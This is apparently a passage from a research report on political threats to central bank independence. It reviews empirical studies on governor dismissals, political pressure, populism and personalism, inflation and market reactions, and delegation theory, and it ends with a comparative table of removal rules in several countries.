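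Judicial removal needs courts that both sides trust, which Poland lacks. It is also slow. Rimšēvičs was convicted almost six years after his arrest and four years after he left office. Courts can remove a governor only for misconduct that someone can prove, not for doing the job badly.

Brazil's timetable meets the objection better than a trial could. Lula could replace his predecessor's governor, Campos Neto, after two years without anyone having to prove that Campos Neto was biased. Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, would have to wait four and a half years for Glapiński's term to end. The drawback of Brazil's timetable is that Lula had appointed seven of the nine board members within two years of taking office, and from then on the bank's independence depended mostly on how those seven voted.

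## What predicts political attacks on central banks

Turkey, Argentina and Poland are well documented because politicians there attacked the central bank. Those cases cannot show how many leaders with similar motives left their central banks alone. To find out how leaders who attack differ from those who don't, researchers have compared many countries over several decades. In most of these studies, they try to predict one of three events: a governor leaves early, a politician presses the bank to change a decision, or the legislature reduces the bank's legal independence.

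### Governors who leave early

The oldest measure is the governor turnover rate. Turkey's central bank changed governors five times between 6 July 2019 and 3 February 2024, or about 1.1 times a year. If every governor served a full five-year term, the rate would be 0.2 a year.

The turnover rate depends on the period chosen, and this one begins and ends with a change of governor. Measured instead from Çetinkaya's appointment in April 2016 to early December 2026, the rate is about 0.47, still well above the danger threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 that Cukierman and colleagues proposed. But the rate would not have helped predict the turnover that began in 2019, because Çetinkaya's two predecessors had each served a full five years and Turkey's recent record still looked normal that June.

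*Political Influence on the Central Bank* (1995), by Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb, measures the share of political transitions between 1950 and 1989, such as election defeats and coups, that were followed within six months by a new central bank governor. They called this share the bank's political vulnerability, and it was higher after more drastic transitions. Some of these changes are coincidence. If a country's turnover rate is 0.25 a year, a new governor will arrive in roughly one six-month period out of eight whatever politicians do, so only the excess over that suggests political influence. The measure also doesn't separate governors whom the new government pushed out from those who would have left anyway.

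*Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) uses data on governors' terms in 137 countries between 1970 and 2004 to estimate the probability that a governor would lose the post in a given year. The probability was higher when elections took place, when the government or regime was unstable, when inflation was high, and when more of the governor's term had passed.

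The finding on inflation complicates the use of the turnover rate as a measure of independence. Countries that replace governors often tend to have high inflation, and many earlier researchers took this as evidence that weak central banks cause inflation. But if governments also replace governors because inflation is high, turnover and inflation would be correlated even if independence had no effect on inflation. When Dreher and his co-authors accounted for this, they no longer found a statistically significant relationship between turnover and inflation across countries.

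Whether high inflation makes governors more likely to lose their jobs is unsettled. An earlier paper by the same three economists, *When is a central bank governor fired?* (2006), listed high inflation as a predictor after re-estimating the model with many combinations of other variables to see which predictors held up. The version they published in 2010, which covered exits before the end of the legal term, still listed elections and instability but not inflation, and it added the ratio of private credit to the size of the economy.

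A central bank governor's early exit matters less if the successor resists government pressure just as firmly. *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) therefore records whether each governor left early and whether a government ally took over, counting successors from the executive branch as allies. It finds that early exits raised inflation only when an ally took over.

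That sign is only a rough guide, and in Turkey it was wrong about three central bank governors. Uysal came from inside the bank, so he would not count as an ally, yet he cut the policy rate from 24% to 8.25%. Ağbal had been running the president's budget office, so he would count, but he raised the rate to 19%. Kavcıoğlu, a newspaper columnist and former lawmaker, would not count, but he cut it to 8.5%. Ioannidou and colleagues used press coverage and a survey of economists, which would probably have worked better for Kavcıoğlu, since he had published his views on interest rates.

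### Pressure on governors who stay

Most attempts to influence a central bank stop short of dismissal. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) built a dataset of these attempts, covering 118 central banks in every quarter from 2010 to 2018, that many later researchers have used. She searched the country reports of two forecasting firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International, for mentions of political pressure or interference. For each instance, she recorded whether the government wanted easier policy (such as lower interest rates) or tighter policy, and whether the bank was reportedly resisting or giving in.

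According to *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder 2024), about 39% of the central banks studied faced political pressure at least once, and 6% faced it in an average quarter. The quarterly share reached 14% in early 2019, the highest in the data. Nearly all the pressure was for easier policy.

Pressure is also concentrated on the same banks. If the 6% of banks pressured each quarter were a random draw, about 22% would face pressure in a given year (1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22). The actual share in an average year was only about 10%, so the same governments must be pressing their banks quarter after quarter. Past pressure is therefore a good predictor of more.

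The strongest political predictor of pressure on a central bank was a nationalist leader or ruling party. Pressure was also more common in less democratic countries and in those with few checks and balances on the executive. In a smaller sample of 32 central banks, pressure was about twice as common under leaders whose speeches other researchers had rated as at least somewhat populist.

Legal independence barely predicted political pressure. On the index Binder used, Turkey's central bank averaged about 0.9 after 2010, around the 90th percentile. But it faced pressure in 60% of quarters and gave in more often than any other bank in the data. *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder's guest post on Econbrowser, reports a partial exception in lower-income countries, where banks with more legal independence faced slightly less pressure.

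Country reports will miss much of what politicians say in private, and they include only what analysts at two firms consider worth mentioning. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) now provides a denser record for the United States. It groups 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 into 7,707 separate events, uses three language models to assess each event, and keeps only those on which at least two agree. In 923 events, a US politician was commenting on the Federal Reserve rather than the reverse. The series spans eight presidential administrations, and politicians pressed the Fed in public long before Donald Trump took office.

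It is hard to tell what prompts political attacks on central banks. Baretti and colleagues acknowledge that politicians tend to call for lower rates when a weak economy already justifies a cut. If a study finds more pressure under a certain type of leader, that may therefore be partly because such leaders governed when the economy was weak.

### Populist leaders and personal parties

Populists claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt or self-serving elite, and unelected economists who raise mortgage costs are an easy target. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, argue that this stance also gives populists an advantage in bargaining with the central bank. Their model borrows from research on international crises. A public quarrel with the bank is risky for a government because it may alarm investors, so most governments avoid one or soon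 back down. A populist government may be willing to take that risk. If the bank believes the government will keep fighting, it may make concessions on interest rates, and the government then has no need to change the law or dismiss anyone.

Gavin and Manger used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 Economist Intelligence Unit reports. They found that populist governments were more likely than others to press their central banks in public, except when financial markets constrained them, and more likely to get lower interest rates. The most populist governments could obtain a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. This is little more than an ordinary quarter-point cut, and much less than Erdoğan got by replacing governors.

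A central bank that cuts interest rates after a politician demands it may have been about to cut them anyway. Gavin and Manger's comparison of populist and non-populist governments helps address this problem, because pressure from non-populist governments did not precede lower rates in the same way. The comparison would not help if populists were better at demanding cuts that were already coming.

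*Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, is the most direct recent test of whether populism weakens independence. It uses annual data on about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and separates changes within a country from differences between countries. When populist rhetoric increased within a country, its central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. The estimates differ widely even though both indices are meant to summarise the same laws, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Countries with more populism on average did not have less independent central banks.

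Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. De Haan's slides on the same research, *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (2025), call Turkey "a clear exception". De Haan and his co-authors suggest that populists may not need to dismiss governors because pressure is enough. This fits Gavin and Manger's model, but it isn't the only explanation. Early dismissals are rare, so a study of 60 countries could easily miss a moderate difference. Populists may also choose loyal governors when a term ends, which no measure of early exits would pick up.

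Populism may also be a proxy for personalism. *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studies personalist parties, which exist mainly to serve their leader's career. Politicians in these parties owe their own careers to the leader, so they rarely object when the leader attacks a central bank. Macky Sall's party in Senegal was personalist but not populist, while the Kirchners' party in Argentina was populist but not personalist.

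Their score uses only facts from before a leader took office, namely whether the leader had founded the party and which positions they had held in it. This avoids the circular reasoning of calling a leader domineering for attacking the central bank and then using that label to explain the attack. But the score misses leaders who take over their party while in office, even though Frantz and colleagues describe Trump as having increased his control over the Republicans between his two terms.

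The data on political pressure come from records compiled by Binder and by Gavin and Manger. As the personalism score rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the estimated chance of pressure to ease policy in a given quarter rises from 1% to 4%. Adding populism to the model barely changed the estimate for personalism, and the estimate for populism was close to zero.

Populism may still matter. Its estimate was 0.075 with a standard error of 0.346, so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.75. The top of that range is more than three-quarters of the estimate for personalism, 0.96, and the effects of populism and personalism are hard to tell apart in a sample of 43 countries.

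Jácome and colleagues (2026) compared countries before and after a new populist government took office with countries that did not get one. They found that central bank lending to the government rose by a cumulative 150% under populists, with the strongest pattern under left-wing populists. Since voters often turn to populists in a crisis, some of these governments would probably have borrowed more whoever led them.

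Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, conclude from their review of the research that non-populist governments also press their central banks. A central bank is safer on average when its country's leaders are neither populist nor nationalist, but it may still come under attack.

### Checks on the executive and changes to the law

*The Limits of Delegation* (Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, 2003) found that governments were less likely to replace central bank governors for political reasons where several veto players shared power, and less likely still where those veto players disagreed strongly. A governor is therefore better protected when an opposing party controls the second chamber than when the president's party does. The evidence ends in the 1990s, before most of the dismissals in Turkey, Nigeria and elsewhere. The countries with many veto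 players are also mostly richer and more stable, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to veto players.

Binder's results on political pressure agree with theirs, and so do Frantz and colleagues' results on legal independence. In 101 democracies from 1991 to 2020, legal independence changed in only about 4% of years. Personalist ruling parties lowered it where legislatures and courts put few constraints on the leader, but had no clear effect where those constraints were strong. This makes sense if, once the other checks are gone, only members of the leader's own party can still stop an attack.

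On average, moving from a personalism score of 0.3 (George W. Bush) to 0.7 (Trump) reduced the index of legal independence by about 1% a year. Most countries don't change the law in a given year, so the 1% comes from a few large cuts and from increases in independence that never happened, rather than from a steady decline everywhere.

Some of the triggers for central bank reform also predict dismissals. Davide Romelli has coded the reforms countries have made since the 1970s, and Romelli (2021) describes four decades of reforms that mostly strengthened independence, then growing pressure on central banks after the 2008 financial crisis. De Haan cites Romelli's finding that independence is lower under nationalist governments. According to Baumann and colleagues, Romelli also found that reforms tend to follow elections and that countries strengthen independence when they take an IMF loan or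 join a currency union.

High inflation can turn a government against its central bank governor, but it can also lead a later government to protect governors better, and both happened in Argentina between 2010 and 2026. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence that central bank independence changed most between 1990 and 2003 in countries that had started with high inflation and little independence, and that long experience of inflation makes governments more willing to grant independence.

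Dictators face few formal limits but have still created central banks that are independent on paper. Cristina Bodea, Ana Carolina Garriga and Masaaki Higashijima argued in *Economic Institutions and Autocratic Breakdown* (2019) that an independent central bank is risky for a dominant ruling party because it restrains the spending that keeps supporters loyal. They found that such regimes were more likely to collapse when the central bank was more independent. This gives autocrats who rely on patronage a strong motive to weaken the bank's independence, although the study examined whether regimes survive, not whether they attack central banks.

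In later work, which Frantz and colleagues cite, Bodea and Garriga argued that the form an attack takes depends partly on how hard the procedure for changing the law is. Hungary partly fits this, because its government could not change the EU treaties and took over the rate-setting council instead of dismissing the governor.

### Attacks that leave no trace

All of these datasets record events, but the most complete control over a central bank may produce none. Suppose that in one country half the governors resist the government, which dismisses a fifth of those who do. In a second country, only one governor in ten dares to resist, and the government dismisses four-fifths of them. The dismissal rate is 10% in the first country and 8% in the second, even though resisting is four times as dangerous in the second. A researcher who used dismissals to measure political control would wrongly conclude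 that the first government had more of it.

Political pressure can also appear to ease when a central bank loses its independence. *Silence is golden*, an article from the International Economic Association, points out that public criticism of Turkey's central bank fell considerably as the bank lost its independence after 2019. A president who can replace the governor overnight has less reason to criticize the current one. This drop in criticism would look like an improvement on Binder's measure or Gavin and Manger's.

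Relying on news reports adds a further bias, because journalists in free countries can report quarrels that censors elsewhere would suppress. Binder found less pressure in democracies even though this bias should make it look more common there, so the true difference is probably larger than the one in the data. The bias is a bigger problem for comparisons over time, because pressure may seem to decline when a government closes newspapers.

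Data on laws record only successful changes, as Frantz and colleagues note, so a bill that fails in parliament counts the same as no attempt. This could exaggerate how much checks and balances deter leaders, because leaders in constrained countries may try just as often but fail. The data also left out some countries until recently. Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* extended the coverage to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and found that the newly added countries tended to give their central banks less legal independence. Researchers who used the older data may have drawn conclusions from countries that were unusually good at protecting their central banks, or that were just more likely to publish their laws.

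The American attempts of 2025 and 2026 would barely show up in the data. Lisa Cook is not the head of the Federal Reserve, so removing her would not have raised the governor turnover rate, and Jerome Powell served out his term as chair. Congress did not change the law. The attempts would appear only in the data on public pressure, which would not distinguish an attempted dismissal from an angry speech.

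### Turkey and the United States as test cases

In these studies, only weak checks on the executive clearly predict all three kinds of attack: dismissing governors, pressuring the bank and cutting its legal independence. Research on pressure and on legal changes repeatedly points to nationalist, populist and personalist leaders, though researchers disagree about which of these labels matters. Elections and political upheaval help predict when governors leave. The evidence on whether inflation predicts attacks is mixed.

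| Predictor | What it helps to predict | Turkey, June 2019 | United States, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks on the executive | Dismissals, pressure, legal cuts | Yes, especially after the 2018 decrees | No, though the president's party controlled Congress |
| Nationalist or populist leader | Pressure, legal cuts | Yes | Yes |
| Party centred on its leader | Pressure; legal cuts where other checks are weak | Yes | Yes |
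| Earlier pressure on the bank | More pressure | Yes, for most of the decade | Yes, in Trump's first term and again in 2025 |
| Recent election or change of government | Dismissals, legal reforms | Yes, in June 2018 | Yes, in January 2025 |
| High inflation | Dismissals, in some studies | Yes, about 16% | No, about 3% |

Someone using this table in June 2019 would have ranked Turkey's central bank among those most at risk. But most of the warning signs had been there for years while governors completed their terms. The main change came in July 2018, when Erdoğan gained the power to appoint and remove governors by himself, a year before he first used it. Nobody could have predicted from the research that he would first dismiss Çetinkaya, who had kept rates high, and then Uysal, who had cut them.

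The warning signs also produce false alarms. Japan was among the seven countries where Binder recorded pressure most often, but no Japanese prime minister dismissed a governor in those years. Even for the leaders most likely to interfere, the probability of pressure in any one quarter is low. If it is 4% and quarters are independent, a leader has a 48% chance of pressing the bank at least once in a four-year term, compared with 15% if it is 1%. The true figures are lower because quarters with pressure cluster together.

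In the United States, one could have used this research to predict public pressure on the Fed with some confidence. Frantz and colleagues published their study after Trump had tried to fire Cook, but Trump's score of 0.7 is based on facts from before his first term, and Binder's work was available years earlier. An attempted dismissal was harder to predict. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's century of history, so a model could learn little about such attempts from past data.

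The studies are more helpful in explaining what happened next. In countries where courts and legislatures constrain the executive, Frantz and colleagues found no clear link between a personalist ruling party and weaker central bank laws, and Keefer and Stasavage found fewer political replacements of governors. By early December 2026, Congress had not weakened the Fed's law. Cook was still in office because five of the nine Supreme Court justices had voted to keep her there.

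## What political pressure does to inflation and markets

Courts kept Lisa Cook in office, but many people expect markets and voters to protect central banks. They argue that if a leader interferes, investors will sell the currency, inflation will rise and voters will punish the leader. Viral Acharya made this argument in India when he warned of the wrath of financial markets. The threat can deter a leader only if the harm comes while the leader still has something to lose and people connect it with the leader.

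### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon was vice president when he lost the 1960 presidential election, and he thought tight money had contributed to his defeat. As president, he made Arthur Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, chair of the Federal Reserve in 1970. In the second half of 1971, with the next election a year away, they met or spoke 34 times. Nixon's secret tapes and Burns's private diary both record heavy pressure for easier policy. In February 1972, Nixon wanted money eased before April so that it would take effect by the November election. He reminded Burns that monetary policy works with a lag and told him, "I really don't care what you do in April".

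*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) presents evidence that Burns gave way to Nixon. Christina and David Romer had earlier estimated that in the last quarter of 1971 the Fed eased by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions explained. Burns also had to overcome objections from his own committee. Between his appointment and the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy, whereas 12 of the 17 between the election and Nixon's resignation were for easier policy. But Burns never admitted in his diary that he had changed policy to please Nixon, and some historians think he sincerely blamed inflation on things like union power.

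### Estimating the effect of pressure

Drechsel used this episode to estimate the effects of political pressure more generally. He searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. The contacts lasted 53 minutes on average. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

A contact is not necessarily pressure, since a president may call the Fed for advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built a statistical model of six quarterly series: the number of contacts, a short-term interest rate, prices, output, government spending and the budget deficit. The model predicts each series from the past values of all six, and treats what it cannot predict as the result of several kinds of shock. Drechsel defined a pressure shock as one that

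- raises the number of contacts, lowers the interest rate and raises prices at first;
- explains more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined.

A shock that adds ten contacts in one quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the finding is that they keep rising long afterwards. Drechsel calculates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year, which voters might not notice.

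Drechsel found no sign that pressure raised output or reduced unemployment. An ordinary rate cut in the same model raises output by about 2% after two years and has only a brief effect on prices. His explanation is that people learn of the pressure and come to expect more inflation, which pushes up prices and cancels the stimulus. But professional forecasters' inflation expectations began to climb only about three years after a pressure shock, so they can hardly explain why output failed to rise in the first two years.

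These estimates are imprecise. The range for output includes both a substantial gain and a substantial loss. The effect on prices is clearly above zero only with a 68% probability range, which is a lenient standard. It is also weaker without the years before 1951, when the Fed was formally less independent.

Nixon also ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in August 1971 and imposed wage and price controls. Responding to an earlier draft of Drechsel's paper, Handlan (2024, *Discussion*) pointed to the decade's many other inflationary shocks. To test this objection, Drechsel looked for a general inflation shock in late 1971 without using the data on contacts. The shock he found raised inflation only briefly. He also added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on an earlier Fed chair as a second episode, with similar results. The estimates still depend heavily on the 1960s and 1970s, because contacts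 became rare later.

### Evidence from other countries

Binder found that political pressure in her data was associated with higher inflation, but the pressure did not necessarily cause it. When inflation is high, central banks raise interest rates, and politicians then complain about the rates.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined a more drastic form of interference, replacing the central bank's governor for political reasons. They read news reports on 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000 and judged 50 of the changes to be politically motivated, 45 of them in emerging markets. They then compared what happened after these 50 changes with what happened elsewhere, adjusting for earlier economic trends. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, but so did economic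 growth.

The growth result conflicts with Drechsel's, and it matters for deterrence because a short boom rewards the leader who interfered. The results may differ partly because the kinds of interference differ. A new governor can keep rates low for years, whereas a president who pressures the existing governor has to keep applying that pressure.

Long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point within two years when the new governor was "unorthodox", for instance willing to help finance the government. They did not rise when a political appointee had conventional views. However, Bolhuis and colleagues classified governors using news from their whole time in office, so a governor may have been classified as unorthodox because of the same policies that raised expectations. Investors could not have used this classification when the governor was appointed.

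### The dispute over legal independence

If interference raises inflation, countries whose laws protect the central bank should have lower inflation. Many studies since the early 1990s have found that they do. Other studies, which took more features of each economy into account, have not, and some found the relationship only in rich countries or in certain periods.

Baumann and colleagues explain why the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation is hard to interpret. Central bank law affects inflation, but high inflation also often prompts reform of the law. Independence and low inflation may also have a common cause, such as effective checks and balances. EconoFact reports that countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation, with Zimbabwe, Argentina and Turkey at one end and the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand at the other.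 A well-run country might therefore have had low inflation regardless of its central bank law.

Independence and inflation can also affect each other over time. Suppose independence lowers inflation this year, and this year's inflation influences whether parliament changes the law next year. If researchers adjust for this year's inflation, they remove part of the effect they want to measure, but if they don't, they may mistake a cause of the new law for its consequence. Ordinary regression has no good solution to this problem. Economists have also looked for something that affects inflation only by changing independence, but they have not found a strong candidate.

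Baumann and colleagues did not find strong support for the view that long-lasting central bank independence necessarily lowers inflation. They used methods that medical researchers developed for treatments that change over time. After mapping how economic and political conditions affect each other, they estimated what average inflation would be after ten years if every country had an independent central bank throughout, and if none did. Their method combines a model of inflation with a model of which countries have independent banks, and its estimates are sound if either model is right.

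This does not prove that independence has no effect. The result depends on the study having included every important common cause, and the study measures independence in law, which can differ greatly from independence in practice. The result is also compatible with Drechsel's and Binder's findings. If the law does little to stop political pressure, that pressure could raise inflation even though legal independence does little to lower it.

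The ECB still defends the traditional case for independence. But its account of the 1970s, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), includes a cause of inflation other than a lack of independence. Both governments and central bankers believed they could get higher employment by accepting only moderately higher inflation. A fully independent central banker who believed this might have made the same mistake.

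### How markets react to a president's demands

Donald Trump had only nine recorded contacts with the Fed chair in his first term, about half as many as Nixon had in a single quarter. He applied pressure in public instead, which lets researchers see how investors responded to it.

*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) studied how Trump's tweets calling for lower rates affected federal funds futures, contracts whose prices reflect the interest rate that traders expect the Fed to set. To limit the influence of other news, it compared the last trade at least six seconds before each tweet with the first trade at least five minutes after it. The expected rate fell by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If traders thought the Fed would either do nothing or cut by a quarter point, the average tweet raised the probability they gave to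 a cut by about one percentage point. Contracts that expired before the next Fed meeting did not move, as expected if traders were reacting to the prospect of a policy change.

The average fall over a full day was 2.15 basis points, or 8.6 percentage points of probability, though other news is more likely to affect the result over a day. The one-day effects added up to 64 basis points for short contracts and 115 for long ones. For comparison, the Fed had raised its rate by 225 basis points between 2015 and 2018.

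Share prices rose within minutes of the tweets, and long-term bond yields fell. Investors who feared for the dollar's future value would have demanded higher yields. A president watching the markets would therefore have been encouraged. Bianchi and colleagues also found signs that the Fed later eased in response to the tweets.

Baretti and colleagues tested whether this was unique to Trump. In their Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025, the language models identified 579 events in which a politician pressed for easier policy and 87 in which one pressed for tighter policy. The models' classifications matched the majority view of three human raters about 81% of the time. Baretti and colleagues then related the number of events on each trading day to that day's change in futures prices.

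Each additional demand for easier policy lowered the rate expected for the current month by 0.91 basis points, which raised the probability of a cut by almost four percentage points. The effect fell to 0.50 basis points three months ahead and faded beyond that. Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, found larger effects at longer horizons. Demands for tighter policy had no clear effect. Only presidents had a detectable effect on prices. Treasury secretaries, senators, representatives and other officials made fewer statements, so their effects are harder to measure.

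Traders may only be reacting to the weak economy that often prompts such demands. To check this, Baretti and colleagues compared the effect under different boards and found it was about 1.5 basis points larger when most of the Fed's governors were appointees of the president's party. A weak economy would justify the same cut whoever sat on the board, so traders apparently expected friendly governors to be more accommodating. If so, a president who wins a majority on the board also makes his public demands more effective.

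The dollar slipped after demands for easier policy, but investors' inflation expectations and measures of expected market volatility did not rise. Investors probably stayed calm because they trusted the Fed to control inflation in the end. If so, the Fed's reputation protects the president from the market reaction that is supposed to restrain him.

Markets also react less to repeated demands. A demand that came after three days without one moved expected rates more than a demand in the middle of a long campaign, and the average effect outside Trump's presidencies was larger, at 1.58 basis points. Markets may have reacted less favorably in his second term. Baretti and colleagues cite preliminary work by Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, who found that Trump's interventions still lowered expected short-term rates but also came with a weaker dollar, falling share prices and higher gold prices.

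### When the punishment comes in time

Nixon's timing worked, because he was re-elected before inflation surged. His approval rating rose during 1972 to 62% around the election, and he won 49 states. Consumer prices were then rising by about 3.5% a year, with his price controls still holding them down. Inflation was close to 9% by the end of 1973 and above 12% a year later, but by then people could also blame an oil embargo. His approval collapsed in 1973, but the Watergate scandal was the obvious reason. Voters did not punish him for easier money, though it may not have won him the election, since he had a weak opponent and Drechsel found no gain in output.

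Voters may re-elect a leader even after very high inflation. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won re-election in Turkey seven months after inflation peaked at 85.5%.

Investors can react much faster than voters, and a fast reaction is most likely to deter a leader who has only made a threat. In April 2025 Trump attacked Fed chair Jerome Powell, and an adviser said the administration was studying whether it could fire Powell. On 21 April US shares fell by more than 2% and the dollar reached a three-year low. New tariffs were also alarming investors that month, so the pressure on the Fed was only part of the reason for these falls. On 22 April Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell, which was easy to say because he had not yet tried to.

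A government that needs to borrow soon is also vulnerable, as Hungary was in early 2012, but only until it can borrow elsewhere.

Markets are a poor deterrent to political interference when investors gain from it, as Argentina's bondholders did when Cristina Fernández offered to pay them from the reserves. They also fail to deter a leader who takes control gradually, because an expected appointment gives investors no sudden news to react to, even if it affects future interest rates more than an angry speech does. A leader who has already dismissed a governor may find that reversing the decision looks weak and doesn't restore investors' trust; Erdoğan, for example, did not reinstate Naci Ağbal when the lira plunged.

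Investors may also stay calm because they expect someone else to stop the leader. US shares rose slightly the day after Trump announced that he had fired Cook. Some investors may have expected the courts to keep her in office, and others may have welcomed the prospect of lower rates. In either case, their reaction gave Trump no reason to reverse his decision.

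## Which features made the protections removable

Markets and voters often punish a leader too late or not at all, so the rules themselves have to provide much of the deterrent against overriding them. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum doubted that rules could do this. Other economists had proposed that governments sign contracts with their central bankers, who would pay a penalty that rose with inflation, set so that low inflation was their best choice. But the government has to enforce the contract, and once workers and firms have agreed on wages, it would rather let the banker inflate. McCallum concluded that such contracts "merely relocate" the time inconsistency problem.

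The same objection applies to most forms of delegation. A government can appoint a strict central banker and a lenient one later, and a parliament can repeal its own central bank law. McCallum was less pessimistic about central banks, because he also denied that a bank free to use its own judgement must produce too much inflation. A banker who understands the temptation to inflate can decline to act on it. But the banker's restraint gives little protection if the government can then replace the banker.

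### The cost of taking the power back

Economists replied by asking what happens when a government faces a penalty for changing the arrangement. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, agreed with McCallum that delegation achieves nothing if the government can revise it freely. Jensen found that a penalty for replacing the banker helps a government that cannot keep a low-inflation promise, but makes the best policy harder to sustain through reputation. This is probably because a government keeps its promises partly out of fear that breaking them will lead to high inflation, and it has less to fear if the penalty would hold inflation down anyway.

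Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reached a more favourable result: when replacing a central banker is costly, more economies can sustain zero inflation than could without delegation. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, was more pessimistic than Jensen. He argued that a government would not choose the ideal contract in the first place, because it would have to commit itself to the contract just as it would to the policy. A cost of changing the contract solves this only if the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

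That standard is demanding, since no real government faces an infinite cost, but a finite one can still prevent most of the harm. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) replied directly to McCallum about where such costs come from. They argued that political institutions can slow a change to the arrangement, reduce what the government gains from it or prevent it altogether. They gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. The Latvian case later supported them, since Latvia could not change the treaty without the consent of every other member state.

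In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a strict central banker but can override the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. In normal times the banker follows their own judgment. When a severe shock hits, the government badly wants a looser policy, and the banker gives way just enough to make overriding not worth the penalty. Lohmann (2003) restates the result in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, writing that the central banker is never dismissed or overridden, but that the bank sometimes partly "caves in".

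The model thus explains how a central bank can have a record without dismissals and still not be independent.

Lohmann thought a central banker could be right to give way to the government. A 2% inflation target makes little sense during a bank run or a war, and a strict banker might stick to it for too long. The possibility of an override gives the government some flexibility in an emergency, but a leader can also see an approaching election as an emergency.

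### An override cost that stops one leader and not another

The inflation-bias formula from the start of the report can show how this works. It is an illustration and not Lohmann's own model, which also includes economic shocks. Suppose that people expect zero inflation and the central bank intends to deliver it. The leader's loss is then ½λk², where k is the extra output the leader wants and λ is the weight the leader puts on output relative to inflation. A leader who overrides the bank and picks the best inflation rate for the moment reduces the loss to ½λk²/(1 + λ). The gain from overriding is the difference between the two:

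½λ²k²/(1 + λ)

With k = 4, a leader with λ = 0.5 gains 1.33 from overriding the bank, and a leader with λ = 1 gains 4. If overriding the bank also loses each leader 2, only the second will do it. The same law can therefore stop protecting the bank when a new leader takes office, even if its wording hasn't changed. With a loss of 2, this happens if the new leader's λ exceeds about 0.64.

The bank can still avoid being overridden by the second leader if it allows some inflation. If it allows 0.59 while people expect zero, the leader's gain from overriding falls to 2, which is no more than the cost of overriding. But people will learn to expect some inflation, which increases the leader's temptation, so the bank has to allow a little more. Expected and actual inflation match at about 1.17, well above zero but far below the 4 that would result if this leader set policy freely. No one is dismissed,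 and most of the benefit of delegation remains.

This outcome requires the bank to know how much the leader wants looser policy and how much an override would hurt the leader. A bank that overestimates this harm will concede too little, and the leader will override it. Real dismissals may often result from such mistakes. Naci Ağbal may have thought that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan would tolerate one more rate increase in March 2021, since Erdoğan had accepted two that winter. Ağbal's dismissal gave every later governor a better idea of what Erdoğan would do.

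### The cases side by side

The table below compares the rules in ten countries. Most entries describe the law when the dispute began, and the last column lists other means the government used or could have used.

| Case | Who could remove the official, on what grounds and how | Could a decree change the rule? | Who made the decisions | Could courts keep the official in place meanwhile? | Outside enforcer | Other levers |
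|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2019–24 | The president, at will under a decree, though the bank's own law allowed only two narrow grounds; no hearing | Yes | A committee whose members the president could also replace | No governor tried; a ruling on the decree-law took almost six years | None | Replacing deputy governors |
| Argentina, 2010 | The president, for misconduct or breach of duty, after hearing a congressional committee | Yes, unless both houses rejected it | The governor and a board | Yes, but only for two weeks | None | New decrees; a new charter in 2012 |
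| Hungary, 2010–13 | National authorities, for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | No | A council of seven | Yes, through the EU court; untested | EU institutions | Filling the council; waiting |
| Nigeria, 2014 and 2023 | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | No, but the law did not mention suspension | The governor and a committee | Not in time | None | Suspension |
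| India, 2018 | The government, without giving a reason | It needed no change | A committee on rates; the governor and board on other matters | No legal protection to enforce | None | Directions to the bank; board appointments |
| Indonesia, 2026 | For a crime, bankruptcy, long absence or incapacity, and perhaps on wider grounds since June | No, but the president's coalition could pass a law | A board | Untested | None | Binding recommendations; appointments |
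| United States, 2025–26 | The president, for cause, after notice and a hearing | No | A committee of twelve, including seven governors with staggered terms | Yes | None | Prosecution; choosing a new chair |
| Latvia, 2018–19 | National authorities, for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | No | The euro area's Governing Council | He returned after a year | The EU court | A criminal trial |
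| Brazil, 2023–24 | The president, for illness, certain convictions or repeated poor performance; the last also needed 41 of 81 senators | No | A board of nine with staggered terms | Untested | None | Filling seats; waiting |
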